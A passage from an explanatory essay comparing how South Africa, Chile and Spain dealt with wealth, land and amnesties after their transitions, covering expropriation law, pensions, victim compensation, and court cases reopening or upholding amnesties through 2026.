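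The economists Aroop Chatterjee, Léo Czajka and Amory Gethin estimated that the richest tenth of South African adults owned about 86 percent of household wealth in 2017, and found no sign that this share had fallen since apartheid ended. In the official income survey for 2022–23, households headed by a white person had an average income nearly five times that of households headed by a black African. The racial makeup of the economic elite has changed somewhat, partly because the government has pressed companies since the 1990s to sell shares to black investors and promote black managers.

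### Why change was slow

The Economic Freedom Fighters (EFF), a left-wing party founded in 2013, blame the property clause. They argue that white settlers took the land by conquest, and that having to pay for its return treats the theft as a valid purchase. At public hearings in 1995, lawyers had similarly warned that a constitutional right to property would entrench the existing distribution, and pointed out that Canada and New Zealand manage without one.

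Hall and Sachs read the clause the opposite way, as obliging the state to reform land ownership and giving it most of the powers it needs. On this view, governments are at fault for not using those powers. A presidential panel on which Hall served in 2018–19 learned that the state had used expropriation to settle 27 land claims but had never used it for redistribution. It also learned that the state's official valuer averaged a property's market value and its value in current use, and ignored the other factors in subsection 3. In 2018 Dikgang Moseneke, a former deputy chief justice, said that he and other judges were disappointed that nobody had brought them a case to test what "just and equitable" meant.

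In one such case, the Msiza family had lived on and farmed land in KwaZulu-Natal since 1936 as labour tenants, who work for a landowner in return for the use of a plot. Successive owners each profited from the rise in the land's value. In 2016 the Land Claims Court set the owner's compensation for the family's plot at 16.6 percent below its estimated market value. The Supreme Court of Appeal overturned the reduction, and the time for a further appeal ran out.

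Parliament used the same clause to put the country's water under public control in 1998 and its minerals in 2002, which also counts against the idea that the constitution blocked reform. Difficulties continued after the state acquired land, because it often kept the land and leased it out. David Rakgase, a black farmer, qualified for a grant to buy the land he was leasing, but he had to sue before a court ruled that the state had breached its constitutional duty by not selling it to him. Hall describes a leasing policy under which recipients rent land from the state for fifty years before they get an option to buy. Researchers have also found that well-connected people and businessmen received farms meant for the poor.

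Some of the delay came from safeguards outside the property clause. Lennon summarises the work of Cherryl Walker, a sociologist who served as a regional land claims commissioner in the late 1990s. At first the Land Claims Court had to approve every settlement, even undisputed ones, because the National Party feared that the new government would seize white farms. Walker also found that the agencies had too little money and time, and that their respective responsibilities were unclear.

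Hall and Sachs have the better case about the wording of the clause, because the government has barely used the power the clause grants and so cannot show that it was too weak. The critics have a stronger argument about cost. If owners can expect something near the market price, a government with many other needs will buy little land, and land reform has usually received less than 1 percent of South Africa's budget. Mandela also promised businessmen in London that there would be no expropriation of property or investments, which went well beyond what the constitution required. Fear of losing investors probably restrained his successors more than the clause's wording did. However, the bankers and foreign investors Hall spoke to seemed able to accept the loss of particular farms, and mainly wanted to know when the state would pay compensation and when it would not.

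### The failed amendment and the Expropriation Act

On 27 February 2018 the ANC and the EFF voted together in Parliament to review the clause. A committee received more than 600,000 written submissions, most of them against an amendment, while most people at its public hearings were in favour. It proposed to "make explicit that which is implicit", namely that the state may sometimes expropriate without compensation. On 7 December 2021 the amendment got 204 votes in favour and 145 against, but needed 267 to pass. The EFF voted against it because it wanted the state to hold all land as custodian.

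Elmien du Plessis, a specialist in property law, had advised the presidential panel that general state custodianship would count as a deprivation of property under subsection 1, not an expropriation, and so would not require compensation. Hall finds it ironic that, on that view, the EFF's own plan did not need the amendment. Hall regards much of the debate as political theatre, which let the ANC look radical while the programme had almost stopped.

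The government then pursued an ordinary law. Ngcukaitobi (2025), in *Expropriation Act*, dates the president's assent to 22 December 2024 and the Act's publication to 24 January 2025. Most accounts say President Cyril Ramaphosa signed it in January, because his office announced the signing the day before publication. Tembeka Ngcukaitobi had set the lower compensation in the Msiza case as an acting judge.

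The South African Government's Act repeats the five factors and adds that "nil compensation" may be just and equitable when the state takes land in the public interest. It gives four examples:

- The owner does not use the land and is mainly waiting for its price to rise.
- A state body got the land for free and does not need it.
- The owner has abandoned the land.
- The land is worth no more than the state has invested in it.

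It also allows nil compensation for land that goes to labour tenants. The state must first try to buy the property on reasonable terms. A working farm would seldom fit any of the four examples, though a court could add to the list.

Three challenges to the Act reached the Western Cape High Court together in August 2026. *Unpacked* (Hawker, 2026) names the challengers as AfriForum, which campaigns for Afrikaners' interests; the Institute of Race Relations, a think tank; and the Democratic Alliance, which sits in the governing coalition. The Democratic Alliance says it supports section 25. According to Engineering News' *DA continues legal action against ‘nil compensation’ in Expropriation Act*, the party holds that the state must pay court-approved compensation for every expropriation.

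The Legal Resources Centre's *AFRA Defends the Constitutionality of the Expropriation Act in Landmark Court Challenge* sets out a rural land rights group's defence of the Act. The group argues that the Act never requires nil compensation and that a court would still weigh each case. It accepts that lower payments will not fix everything wrong with land reform, but says that inflated costs have slowed it. It also says that landowners who profited from generations of unpaid labour should not receive public money as well when the tenants get the land.

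The Common Sense's *Expropriation Act is Unconstitutional* (2025) reports that Ramaphosa conceded in court papers that three subsections of the Act were unconstitutional, because they mistakenly let the state take property before the owner could challenge it in court. He asked the judges to correct them. After five days of argument, the court postponed the case until later in 2026, according to Daily Friend, which the Institute of Race Relations publishes.

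The Act had still not come into force by the middle of 2026 because the president had not proclaimed a starting date, according to Moonstone's *SCA’s property rights ruling has lessons for new expropriation law*. Courts kept applying the apartheid-era Expropriation Act of 1975 together with section 25, as the Supreme Court of Appeal did in *NAD Property Income Fund v South African National Roads Agency* (2026). The rules for paying compensation below the market price were still largely untested thirty years after the constitution allowed it.

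### Chile: firms, pensions and copper

The Chilean junta's 1980 constitution guaranteed property and gave expropriated owners full compensation, so the junta did not need a special clause to protect the assets it had sold. By 1990 the buyers had also become large employers, and the Concertación's economists wanted them to keep investing.

In the 1970s the junta returned or sold hundreds of firms that Allende's government had taken over. In the second half of the 1980s it sold some thirty large state companies, including the main electricity, telephone and steel firms. Some went to insiders. Julio Ponce Lerou, then Pinochet's son-in-law, managed state companies for the junta and later gained control of Soquimich, a mining company that is now one of the world's largest lithium producers. A committee of the lower house investigated the sales in the mid-2000s and put the state's losses at more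 than two billion dollars, but the companies stayed with their owners.

Pensions tied ordinary workers to the new economy. From 1981 new employees had to pay 10 percent of their wages into individual accounts run by private companies, and employers paid nothing towards them. The armed forces and the police kept their own, more generous state scheme. The accounts helped finance Chilean business, so any plan to abolish them threatened the stock market as well as the companies that ran them. But the pensions disappointed most people. The scheme's designers had suggested that workers would retire on about 70 percent of their final pay. Many got far less, because they had earned little, worked for years without a contract or lived longer than the designers expected.

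The junta did not sell the big copper mines, which Allende had nationalised in 1971. It kept them in a state company, Codelco, whose revenue helped to pay for weapons. A secret law, which the junta rewrote, gave the armed forces a tenth of Codelco's export sales, even if that exceeded the company's profit. When copper prices rose in the 2000s, the armed forces received far more than planned. Congress repealed the law in September 2019, 29 years after the handover, and moved military purchases into a fund that it approves.

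Chile's elected governments changed what they could through taxes and spending. In 1990 Aylwin won National Renewal's votes for higher taxes on companies and consumption, and spent the money on social programmes. The economy also grew quickly. On the official measure of the time, poverty fell from 39 percent in 1990 to 14 percent in 2006. Income inequality fell more slowly, and Chile remained one of the most unequal members of the OECD.

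A fare rise of 30 pesos set off Chile's protests of October 2019. Their best-known slogan, "It's not 30 pesos, it's 30 years", blamed the years since 1990, when elected governments had been in charge. More than a million people marched in Santiago on 25 October. They complained about pensions, private health insurance, student debt and water rights, most of which dated back to the junta's laws. The protests are good evidence that many Chileans had lost patience with the economic settlement, but they show less clearly what people wanted in its place, since voters later rejected both drafts of a new constitution.

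People showed the same ambivalence about pensions. Congress allowed three partial withdrawals of savings in 2020 and 2021, and people took out about 50 billion dollars. Many wanted a better pension but also regarded the money in their accounts as their own. A January 2025 reform made employers contribute as well and directed part of the new money to a common insurance fund. The private companies still manage the accounts.

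### Spain: a wage bargain and late payments

On 25 October 1977, less than two weeks after the lower house approved the amnesty, Spain's main party leaders signed an economic agreement called the Moncloa Pacts. The signatories ranged from the Communists to Franco's former minister Manuel Fraga. Prices were rising by about 26 percent a year, and unions wanted wages to catch up.

The pacts' central term tied wage rises for 1978 to the inflation the government expected, about 22 percent, instead of the previous year's inflation. Matching past inflation would have led companies to raise prices to cover the higher wages, which would have kept inflation going. In return, the government promised a progressive income tax, a wealth tax, more school places and better unemployment benefits, and it made tax fraud a crime. Inflation fell to about 16 percent by the end of 1978, but unemployment kept rising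 and passed 20 percent in the mid-1980s. The pacts called for immediate restraint from workers, while owners kept their assets and faced higher taxes later. They included no inquiry into how people had become rich under Franco.

Some of that wealth had come directly from the losers of the civil war. A February 1939 law let special courts fine supporters of the Republic and confiscate their property, even after their deaths. The regime also seized the buildings, newspapers and bank accounts of parties and trade unions. Under a 1986 law, democratic governments returned or paid for much of what the unions had lost, and they did the same for parties under a 1998 law. Families got no comparable right to recover a confiscated house or shop. The Democratic Memory Law of 2022 ordered an audit of seized property but did not itself return any.

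Spain did compensate victims, paying €22.16 billion to 611,828 people between 1976 and the end of 2024, or about €36,000 each, according to a government commission's count reported in *Spain has granted an average of €36,000 to each recognized victim* (Junquera, 2026). Payments varied widely. For a death or disappearance, 113,095 families received pensions totaling almost €36,000 per family, while the 60,683 former political prisoners received €397 million in all, about €6,500 each. The total covers only victims on the Republican side, because Franco had compensated his own side during the dictatorship. For many the money came late, and by the end of 2024 only 3,582 people still received the pension for a death or disappearance.

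### Paying victims and taking back gains

Suppose an official took a shop worth 100 from a family, and his son owns it now. If the state pays the family 100 from taxes, the family recovers its loss, but the son keeps the shop. The family also pays a little of its own compensation through its taxes. If the state instead takes the shop and returns it to the family, the son loses the gain and taxpayers owe nothing. Almost all of Spain's €22 billion was the first kind of compensation, paid by taxpayers rather than by the people who held the gains.

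| Measure | Who pays | What happens to the gains |
|---|---|---|
| Spain's pensions for victims | Taxpayers | Holders keep them |
| South African land claims settled near the market price | Taxpayers | Owners exchange land for money |
| Expropriation with nil compensation | The present owner | The owner loses the land's full value |
| A levy on wealth or companies | The wealthy or shareholders | The state recovers a part, in whatever form people hold it |

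South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission proposed a wealth tax and, as another option, a one-off contribution of 1 percent of the value of every company on the Johannesburg stock exchange. The government rejected such a tax in 2003. In a rare case of direct recovery, a Spanish court in 2020 ordered Franco's heirs to hand over the Pazo de Meirás, a manor house in Galicia that supporters had given him during the civil war. The court found that the supporters had presented it to him as head of state and that his later purchase of it was a sham.

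South African officials have also valued land differently for claimants and owners. Hall points out that people who take money for a land claim receive the land's value at the time they lost it, adjusted for consumer prices. Suppose a farm was worth 1,000 rand when the state took it, and consumer prices have since risen fiftyfold and farm prices a hundredfold. The family would get 50,000 rand, while an owner who sold the same farm to the state at the market price would get 100,000.

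Gains become harder to take back over time because the current owner of the property may not be the person who profited. More than 5 percent of South Africa's farmland changed hands each year between 1995 and 2008. If 5 percent changed hands every year and every farm was equally likely to be sold, about 71 percent would have a new owner after 24 years. Hall reports that most private owners of farmland in 2018 had not owned it in 1994. Many white farmers had sold land that their families had developed with state support, received full price for it, and invested the money elsewhere. Expropriation now would take the land from the buyer, who may have paid for it with a bank loan. A wealth tax could still reach the seller, but it would also reach people whose money had nothing to do with apartheid.

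## How the courts and later governments reopened the amnesties

Stolen land became harder to recover as it passed to new owners. Delay also prevents prosecutions, because a criminal charge ends when the accused dies. An amnesty may therefore need to last only thirty or forty years to protect its beneficiaries for good. Chile's courts stopped applying the country's amnesty while many of the officers it covered were still alive. Spain's courts still apply the 1977 amnesty law. In South Africa, the dispute is about the people who did not get amnesty, because prosecutors have brought hardly any of them to court.

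### Chile: a crime with no end date

A 1997 reform enlarged Chile's Supreme Court from 17 to 21 members and made judges retire at 75. New judges replaced many of those from the junta's time. In September 1998 the court ordered a lower court to reopen the case of Pedro Poblete's disappearance, which judges had closed under the amnesty decree. It reasoned that the junta had declared a state of war in 1973, so the Geneva Conventions applied and the state could not pardon grave breaches of them.

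On 16 October 1998 British police arrested Pinochet in London because Baltasar Garzón, an investigating judge in Madrid, wanted to try him in Spain. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled in March 1999 that a former head of state could face extradition for torture, but only for acts after late 1988, when the UN torture convention bound the countries involved. Chile's amnesty could not stop the case, because it had no force in a British court. President Frei's government, which included socialists whom the dictatorship had driven into exile, argued that Chile should deal with Pinochet itself. After more than sixteen months Britain released him on medical grounds, and he flew home in March 2000.

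That August the Supreme Court removed Pinochet's immunity as a senator by 14 votes to 6. Judge Juan Guzmán charged him over the Caravan of Death, a military squad that had flown from town to town in October 1973 killing political prisoners. The courts ended that prosecution in 2002 because Pinochet had dementia. Judges later found him fit to face other charges, but he died in December 2006 before any court reached a verdict on them.

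Guzmán had got past the amnesty by using an ordinary rule that a kidnapping continues for as long as the victim is missing. Suppose soldiers seized a man in October 1973 and nobody has seen him since. If a judge finds that they shot him that night, the crime is a murder committed in 1973, and the amnesty covers it. If there is no body or other proof of death, the judge cannot say when the kidnapping ended. The amnesty covered only acts up to 10 March 1978, so it does not apply, and the time limit for prosecution has not begun to run.

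The Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in 1999, when it let Guzmán charge the squad's commander and other officers over 19 missing prisoners. In November 2004, the court upheld prison sentences against Manuel Contreras, the former head of the secret police, and several of his men for the 1975 disappearance of Miguel Ángel Sandoval, a tailor. Church lawyers had first brought charges against Contreras 26 years before this ruling.

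Hardly anyone believed that the missing were still alive in captivity, so the doctrine rested on a fiction. It also treated similar crimes very differently, since an officer who had left a body in the street kept his amnesty while one who had buried his victim in secret lost it. In principle, this gave the second officer a reason to reveal the grave, because proof of an early death might bring his crime back within the amnesty. In January 2001, after talks with human rights lawyers, the armed forces handed over information on 200 of the disappeared and reported that soldiers had thrown most of them into the sea, lakes or rivers. Some of the information turned out to be false.

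Elvira Gómez could not use the kidnapping doctrine, because she had seen the police shoot her husband, Luis Almonacid. A military court closed her case under the amnesty in 1997, and the Supreme Court let that decision stand. She went to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind the states that accept its authority. Chile had accepted that authority only for events after 11 March 1990, so the court could rule on the later refusal to prosecute but not on the killing.

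In September 2006 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled that Almonacid's murder was a crime against humanity, because the police had killed him as part of a systematic attack on civilians. It held that a state may not grant amnesty for such crimes, so the decree could have no legal effect in his case or in similar ones. The court also found that Chile had broken the American Convention on Human Rights simply by keeping the decree in its law for sixteen years after the handover, even though some Chilean judges had stopped applying it.

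In December 2006 Chile's Supreme Court held in another case that neither an amnesty nor a time limit could bar the prosecution of a crime against humanity, so judges no longer had to treat dead victims as possibly still alive. The decree has lost most of its force, although Congress has never repealed it. By the end of 2015 the courts had passed final sentences on 344 former agents, of whom 117 were in prison. Another rule was part of the reason the others were not.

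### A discount for old crimes

Chilean law gives prosecutors fifteen years to bring charges for the gravest crimes. Under a rule called half-prescription (*media prescripción*), the judge may reduce the sentence if at least half of that time has passed before the accused appears in court. The reduction can be large because prison terms are set in bands, and the judge can move down more than one. Moving down two bands reduces a term of ten to fifteen years to one of three to five years, which a convict could often serve outside prison.

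The Supreme Court applied this discount to crimes that, by its own reasoning, had no time limit and so no halfway point. In *Landmark supreme court decision ends the reduced sentences for crimes against humanity* (Fernández, 2026), Karinna Fernández, a lawyer who represented some of the victims' families, reports that state agents convicted of killings and disappearances received very short sentences or went free. Fernández attributes the practice partly to judges who still supported Pinochet.

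The families went back to the Inter-American Court, which ruled in March 2024, in *Vega González and others v. Chile*, that the discount was a form of impunity. It ordered Chile to review or annul the reduced sentences in 14 criminal cases. Chile's Supreme Court complied in December 2025. According to MercoPress' *Chile's Supreme Court rules against dictatorship criminals* (2026), the Supreme Court ordered four people back to prison and lengthened the sentences of 24 others. Contreras received no new sentence because he had died. The judges also said that old age did not excuse anyone from serving a term.

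Courts rarely reopen a final criminal judgment to make a punishment harsher, because people need to know that a case is over, and a man who has served his sentence has relied on the court that gave it. The Supreme Court answered that these judgments had been final only in appearance, because the reductions had helped the guilty escape punishment. That reasoning goes further than the Almonacid ruling, because in 2006 the courts refused to honour a pardon that the junta had given its own agents, whereas in 2025 they overrode sentences that the judges of a democracy had chosen. The decision directly changed the outcome in only the 14 cases that the Inter-American Court had listed, although both Fernández and MercoPress present it as the end of the discount for crimes against humanity.

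### Sentence cuts under Kast

On 11 March 2026, less than three months after that decision, José Antonio Kast became president of Chile. He has professed admiration for Pinochet, as AFP notes in *Kast raises ghosts of the past for Chile dictatorship victims* (2026). A president cannot restore the amnesty decree against Supreme Court rulings, but his government can influence how long convicts stay in prison.

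The first accusation came in April from three former members of the state's human rights programme, whom the new government had dismissed. They alleged that the justice minister, Fernando Rabat, was granting a "passive pardon" by telling the programme's lawyers, through its new head, to stay out of hearings on shorter or alternative sentences. Old or sick convicts could then ask to leave prison with no state lawyer to oppose them. Rabat denied giving any such instruction. EU SEE's *Passive pardons granted by the Ministry of Justice to criminals*, an alert from a project that monitors conditions for civil society, reports three cases that appear to fit the allegation.

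In October the Chilean broadcaster Radio Bío Bío identified three former agents who had gone free after the ministry shortened their sentences. El Clarín de Chile's *Caso Rabat* (2026) gives the details.

| Former agent | Crime | Sentence cut |
|---|---|---|
| Miguel Arias, national police | Kidnapping of Justo Flores | 9 months |
| Manuel Cabezas, air force | Torture of two detainees | 8 months |
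| César Acuña, secret police | Kidnappings linked to the disappearance of opponents | 19 months |

Rabat signed the first two decrees, and a deputy standing in for him signed the third. The decrees used a law that rewards outstanding behaviour in prison with a shorter term, though Congress later restricted it for some kinds of crime. Rabat told the lower house that his ministry had at first refused some requests, but changed its position because courts had overturned such refusals. He said the minister has no power to reconsider the merits once the prison authorities have approved a convict's conduct and the convict meets the legal conditions.

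The courts had not ruled consistently, so the minister had more room to refuse than his account implies. Buitrago (2026) reports in *5 víctimas siguen desaparecidas* that the previous government, under President Gabriel Boric, refused requests from the former agents in Acuña's case in September 2025. The law academic Claudio Nash suggested that sentence cuts might help the convicts without the political damage of a presidential pardon. But the change of policy also benefited people convicted of sexual crimes against children, whom no government would want to be seen helping. El Clarín de Chile, a left-wing outlet that gives the critics plenty of space, concluded that the releases were well documented but that nobody had yet proved a deliberate policy behind them.

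Acuña had been serving ten years for the 1987 kidnapping of five members of the Manuel Rodríguez Patriotic Front, an armed group that fought the dictatorship. The five are still missing. The 1978 amnesty could not have covered a crime committed nine years later, so his release shows how much can depend on prison rules that are not in any transition agreement. In November the Supreme Court declined to admit a petition against the release. *La otra cara de las rebajas de penas* (Buitrago, 2026) reports that the families' lawyers planned another challenge in the Santiago appeals court and did not rule out going abroad again.

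Outright pardons have moved more slowly. In August Kast said he intended to pardon 14 people, but their crimes dated from the protests of 2019 (Seguel, *Amnistía Internacional sobre indultos*, 2026). Between March and 8 October the justice ministry received 182 requests for individual pardons and decided one, which it refused. It would not reveal how many requests came from people convicted of the dictatorship's crimes (La Prensa Austral, *182 condenados esperan el perdón del Presidente Kast*, 2026). Kast's allies to the right complained that he had promised pardons for former soldiers and police and had not delivered them. Meanwhile, victims' relatives were calling on Congress to approve a constitutional accusation, the Chilean form of impeachment, against Rabat (Seguel, *Víctimas de la dictadura tras la rebaja de condenas a criminales*, 2026).

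### Spain: the amnesty that held

Ten years after he had Pinochet arrested, Garzón tried a similar argument in Spain. In October 2008 he opened an inquiry into the disappearance of more than 114,000 people during the civil war and the early years of the dictatorship. He treated the disappearances as illegal detentions that had never ended, because the captors had not revealed where the victims were. He reasoned that neither the time limits nor the 1977 amnesty therefore applied. The state prosecutor objected, and within weeks Garzón gave up the case and passed what remained of it to local courts. The National Court then ruled that he had never had jurisdiction.

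Manos Limpias, a far-right organisation that calls itself a trade union, brought a private prosecution against Baltasar Garzón for knowingly exceeding his powers. The Supreme Court acquitted him by six votes to one on 27 February 2012, finding that he had misread the law but had not deliberately flouted it. By then he was no longer a judge, because the same court had convicted him earlier that month of illegally recording conversations between lawyers and their clients in a corruption case.

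The court acquitted Garzón but rejected his legal grounds for the investigation. It refused to treat the detentions as continuing, since nobody could reasonably think that a person whom gunmen seized in 1936 had stayed in captivity for decades. It also held that Spain could not apply the category of crimes against humanity to acts committed before Spanish law contained it. The judges defended the amnesty too, reasoning that an elected parliament had passed it with the support of the dictatorship's opponents, so it was not a pardon by the victors for their own crimes. They held that only parliament could repeal it, and that a criminal court could not hold an inquiry merely to establish the truth when there was nobody left to punish.

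This history partly explains the difference from Chile. Chile's decree was a self-amnesty, while Marcelino Camacho voted for the Spanish law. But the Spanish families also lacked a regional court that would take their side. In March 2012 the European Court of Human Rights declared inadmissible a complaint about Luis Dorado, a socialist deputy who had disappeared in July 1936, because his relatives had waited too long to bring it. The Inter-American Court did not have to consider a delay of seventy years in Elvira Gómez's case.

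Some of the victims got around the amnesty by turning to Argentina, whose courts can try crimes against humanity committed anywhere. Relatives filed a complaint in Buenos Aires in April 2010, and Judge María Servini took it up. In 2013 she asked Spain to hand over former members of its security forces, among them Antonio González Pacheco, the inspector who had received a medal in 1977. She could not make Spain cooperate, and its National Court refused in 2014 because the time limit for prosecuting torture had expired. González Pacheco died in 2020 without facing trial. In 2021 Servini charged Rodolfo Martín Villa, a minister in Suárez's government, over killings by police during the transition, but an Argentine appeals court cancelled the charges that December for lack of evidence.

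Parliament has mostly legislated on matters the amnesty did not cover. A 2007 law declared the dictatorship's political courts illegitimate, though it did not annul their verdicts, and offered public money to families who wanted to open graves. The conservative Popular Party stopped this funding while it governed from 2012 to 2018. The Democratic Memory Law, in force since 21 October 2022, annulled the verdicts, made the state responsible for searching for the missing, and created a prosecutor's office to investigate past abuses. Its drafters chose not to repeal the 1977 amnesty, but one clause requires judges to interpret every Spanish law, including the amnesty, in line with international law, which does not allow amnesties for crimes against humanity.

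Fernandez-Torne and Ouziel (2022), in *Democratising and decolonising Spain*, call the law an important advance that still leaves the guilty unpunished and the victims without financial compensation. They argue that Spain's amnesty bars punishment but not investigation. The Chilean junta's justice minister once made the same distinction about Chile's amnesty. Opponents regard even the law's limited measures as an attack on the spirit of 1978, and the Popular Party's leader, Alberto Núñez Feijóo, has promised to repeal it if he becomes prime minister.

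The new clause has not yet led to a trial. In 2021, before Parliament added it, the Constitutional Court refused to hear the case of Gerardo Iglesias, a former Communist leader who wanted judges to investigate his torture under Franco. In September 2023 Julio Pacheco told a Madrid judge how police had tortured him in 1975, becoming the first torture victim of the dictatorship to testify as a complainant in a Spanish criminal court. Repealing the amnesty might not have changed either case much. As in Chile, the accused could still invoke whichever law favoured them most, and the time limits on prosecution would apply unless judges accepted that crimes against humanity have none.

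### South Africa: the prosecutions that did not follow

South Africa's exchange of amnesty for confession depended on prosecuting the people who stayed silent. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission (TRC) referred about 300 cases to prosecutors for further investigation. Only a handful were successfully prosecuted, according to ABC News' *Former South African president denies impeding investigation and prosecution of apartheid-era cases* (2026).

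The Cradock Four are the best-known example. Security police murdered the four activists, Matthew Goniwe, Fort Calata, Sparrow Mkonto and Sicelo Mhlauli, in the Eastern Cape in June 1985. In 1999 the amnesty committee refused amnesty to six policemen who had applied for it over the killings. Prosecutors knew the policemen's names and what they had admitted, although the law barred them from using an applicant's own evidence against him. They never brought the six to trial, and all have since died.

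Anton Ackermann, who led the unit responsible for these cases, later described under oath how the prosecutions stalled. In November 2004 he was about to have three policemen arrested for trying to kill Frank Chikane, a clergyman and anti-apartheid leader, by poisoning his clothes in 1989. A justice ministry official phoned to say the case should wait, and Ackermann's superior told him to stop. The following year the government gave prosecutors new guidelines that let them drop a case if the suspect disclosed what he had done. This would have repeated the TRC's exchange of amnesty for disclosure, but without its public hearings or its deadline.

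Adriaan Vlok, the police minister at the time of the attack on Chikane, and his former police chief were the only senior figures to face a court in these years. In 2007 they and three others pleaded guilty and received suspended sentences. Victims' families challenged the guidelines, and in December 2008 the High Court struck them down because they amounted to an unconstitutional second amnesty.

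Later cases gave the families more evidence. In 2017 a judge found that police had murdered Ahmed Timol, an activist who fell from a Johannesburg police building in 1971. An earlier inquest had ruled his death a suicide. Prosecutors charged João Rodrigues, a former police clerk, who asked the courts to stop the case because 47 years had passed. The Supreme Court of Appeal refused in June 2021. The court noted that the executive had adopted a policy of not prosecuting the TRC's cases, and that the state's lawyers had conceded this. Rodrigues died that September, before his trial.

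One explanation for why the ANC government protected police who had killed the party's members is that its own leaders might have been prosecuted next. In 1997 the amnesty committee granted a collective amnesty to 37 senior ANC figures who had accepted political responsibility for the movement's actions but had not described any particular crime. A court overturned the decision, and in 1999 the committee refused them amnesty, so they too could be prosecuted. Vusi Pikoli, who became head of the National Prosecuting Authority (NPA) in 2005, later testified that ministers feared prosecutions of the police would lead to charges against the ANC. Leaving all the files closed could therefore benefit both sides of the old conflict and harm only the victims.

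### The Khampepe Commission

In January 2025, 25 families and survivors, led by Fort Calata's son Lukhanyo, sued the government for its failure to prosecute, seeking damages and a declaration that it had violated their rights. During settlement talks President Ramaphosa agreed to hold an inquiry, the Presidency confirmed. In May 2025 he appointed Sisi Khampepe, a retired Constitutional Court judge, to find out whether anyone had tried to stop the cases. The former presidents Thabo Mbeki and Jacob Zuma applied to have Khampepe removed, but the Constitutional Court dismissed their application on 31 August 2026 (Thamm 2026, *Ex-presidents fail in bid to remove Sisi Khampepe*).

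Mbeki was president from 1999 to 2008, when most of the alleged interference took place. He filed an 82-page statement on 5 October, which Thamm describes in *‘Bodyguard of lies’* (2026), and gave evidence on 19 October. He called the accusation of secret deals "a complete fabrication" and testified that he had never ordered, authorised or approved ending any investigation or prosecution. He also said he had no reason to do so. Only the NPA could prosecute, so in his view it must explain why it had not.

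Much of the questioning concerned Mbeki's contacts with the old security forces. He acknowledged meeting former generals, but said they had come to the ANC in 1996, while the TRC was at work, to say they would not apply for amnesty unless de Klerk and his cabinet did too. He told the inquiry that the ANC had offered to speak to de Klerk, and that its leaders had applied collectively to try to set an example (allAfrica's *South Africa: Mbeki Denies Secret Deals With Apartheid-Era Generals* (2026)). His critics point to his April 2003 speech to Parliament, in which he said that prosecutors, working with the intelligence agencies, could make lawful arrangements with people willing to disclose past crimes. They believe this made interference possible. Mbeki cites the same speech in his defence, because in it he left the decisions to the director of public prosecutions (Sokutu's *‘The NPA should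 take full responsibility for failing TRC victims and families’* (2026)).

Other members of his party's governments have denied responsibility. Brigitte Mabandla, his justice minister, told the inquiry that she had never instructed Silas Ramaite, a senior prosecutor, to halt cases (Thamm, *Former justice minister Brigitte Mabandla denies instruction to halt post-TRC prosecutions*, 2026). Lukhanyo Calata testified that in 2017 John Jeffery, then the deputy justice minister, had described the lack of prosecutions as part of the "negotiated settlement" at CODESA. Jeffery denied saying so, according to allAfrica's *South Africa: 'No Political Decision' to Halt Apartheid Prosecutions* (2026).

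If Calata's account is right, a minister believed the transition included a term that appears in none of its documents and contradicts the written one. Such a term would be hard to reconcile with the dates, because CODESA collapsed in 1992 and the National Party was still trying to get an amnesty without disclosure a year later. An informal understanding after 1996 fits the record better, though nobody has produced an agreement. An agreement may also have been unnecessary, if officials saw that their ministers did not want these trials.

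Mbeki's denial does not disprove the policy that the state's lawyers conceded in the Timol case, or the sworn accounts of the men who ran the prosecutions, but it leaves open who made the decision. Former prosecutors have told the inquiry about interference during his presidency. Mbeki has yet to be cross-examined, and the commission had set no date for it when allAfrica published *Afrique du Sud* (2026). Political pressure probably does not explain every failure, because documents had disappeared and witnesses and suspects were dying.

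The Khampepe Commission was due to report by 18 December 2026. On 26 November Ramaphosa extended its term for the third time, because many witnesses had yet to testify. It must now finish its inquiry by 31 March 2027 and deliver its report by 31 May, according to SAnews' *Khampepe Commission term extended* (2026). Prosecutors have charged two former members of the security police with crimes against humanity over the deaths of three student activists in a 1982 explosion. In April 2025 the High Court ruled that it was not too late to try the two.

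### Whether reopening breaks a promise

Defenders of amnesties make two objections to reopening them. The first is that it is unfair to officers who gave up power, or at least did not fight to keep it, because they had been told they would not go to prison. The second is that it may harm people in other countries, whose dictators may decide it is safer to stay in power after seeing courts set aside such promises.

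The second objection, like the bargain over disarmament, can be put in numbers. Suppose a ruler values staying in office at 50, a safe retirement at 70, and retirement followed by a trial at 10. If *q* is the chance that his amnesty holds, leaving is worth 70*q* + 10(1 − *q*), which exceeds 50 only if *q* is more than two-thirds. At *q* = 0.8, leaving is worth 58, so he goes. If Pinochet's arrest persuades him that *q* is only 0.6, leaving is worth 46, so he stays, and his people remain under his rule because of legal action taken in another country.

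The result depends heavily on when the trial comes. British police arrested Pinochet at 82, more than eight years after he left the presidency, and he had commanded the army for most of that time. If a ruler expects ten comfortable years before any trial, he might value that outcome at 40 instead of 10. Leaving is then worth 58 even at *q* = 0.6, and he leaves if *q* is above one-third. A ruler who is about to lose power anyway has even less reason to hold out for a perfect guarantee. A ruler may respond to a weak promise by asking for something firmer, such as control of the army or a veto in the Senate, which a country could find harder to live with than an amnesty.

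The usual reply to the first objection is that the victims never promised anything. Nobody asked Elvira Gómez about the 1978 decree, and she did not agree to it. The families who brought the AZAPO case had opposed South Africa's amnesty from the start. On this view, politicians can give up only their own claims against their former enemies, not a widow's claim against the man who shot her husband.

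Taken alone, this reply is too broad. Elected parliaments routinely bind people who voted against them, and no peace agreement could survive if everyone who disliked it were free to ignore it. How far a parliament's promise can bind victims depends on who made the promise and whether anyone spoke for the victims, and the three countries differ in this respect.

Chile's officers have the weakest grounds for complaining that their amnesty was reopened. The junta's amnesty decree was not part of any bargain, and the Concertación had promised to try to end it. The opposition did take office under a legal order that included the amnesty, which it could not yet change, and the officers may have counted on that. But the opposition did not thereby promise to keep the amnesty permanently.

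Spain's police can point to an actual agreement, approved by an elected parliament that included many of Franco's former prisoners. But Donato Fuejo Lago told that parliament in 1977 that socialists would amend or replace the law in better times, so he was plainly not promising that it would last. The families of people shot in 1936 had less of a voice in the debate than the former prisoners, since many did not yet know where their relatives' bodies were.

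South Africa keeps its amnesty bargain when it prosecutes people who were refused amnesty or never applied for it. Victims lost the right to sue those who confessed, and in return the state promised that the rest could still be tried. If officials blocked those trials, the state broke its promise to the victims and treated policemen who had told the truth in public worse than colleagues who had said nothing. Other countries that offer amnesty in return for confession will find it harder to persuade anyone to come forward if silence proved just as safe in South Africa.

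## What the evidence says about the results of negotiated transitions

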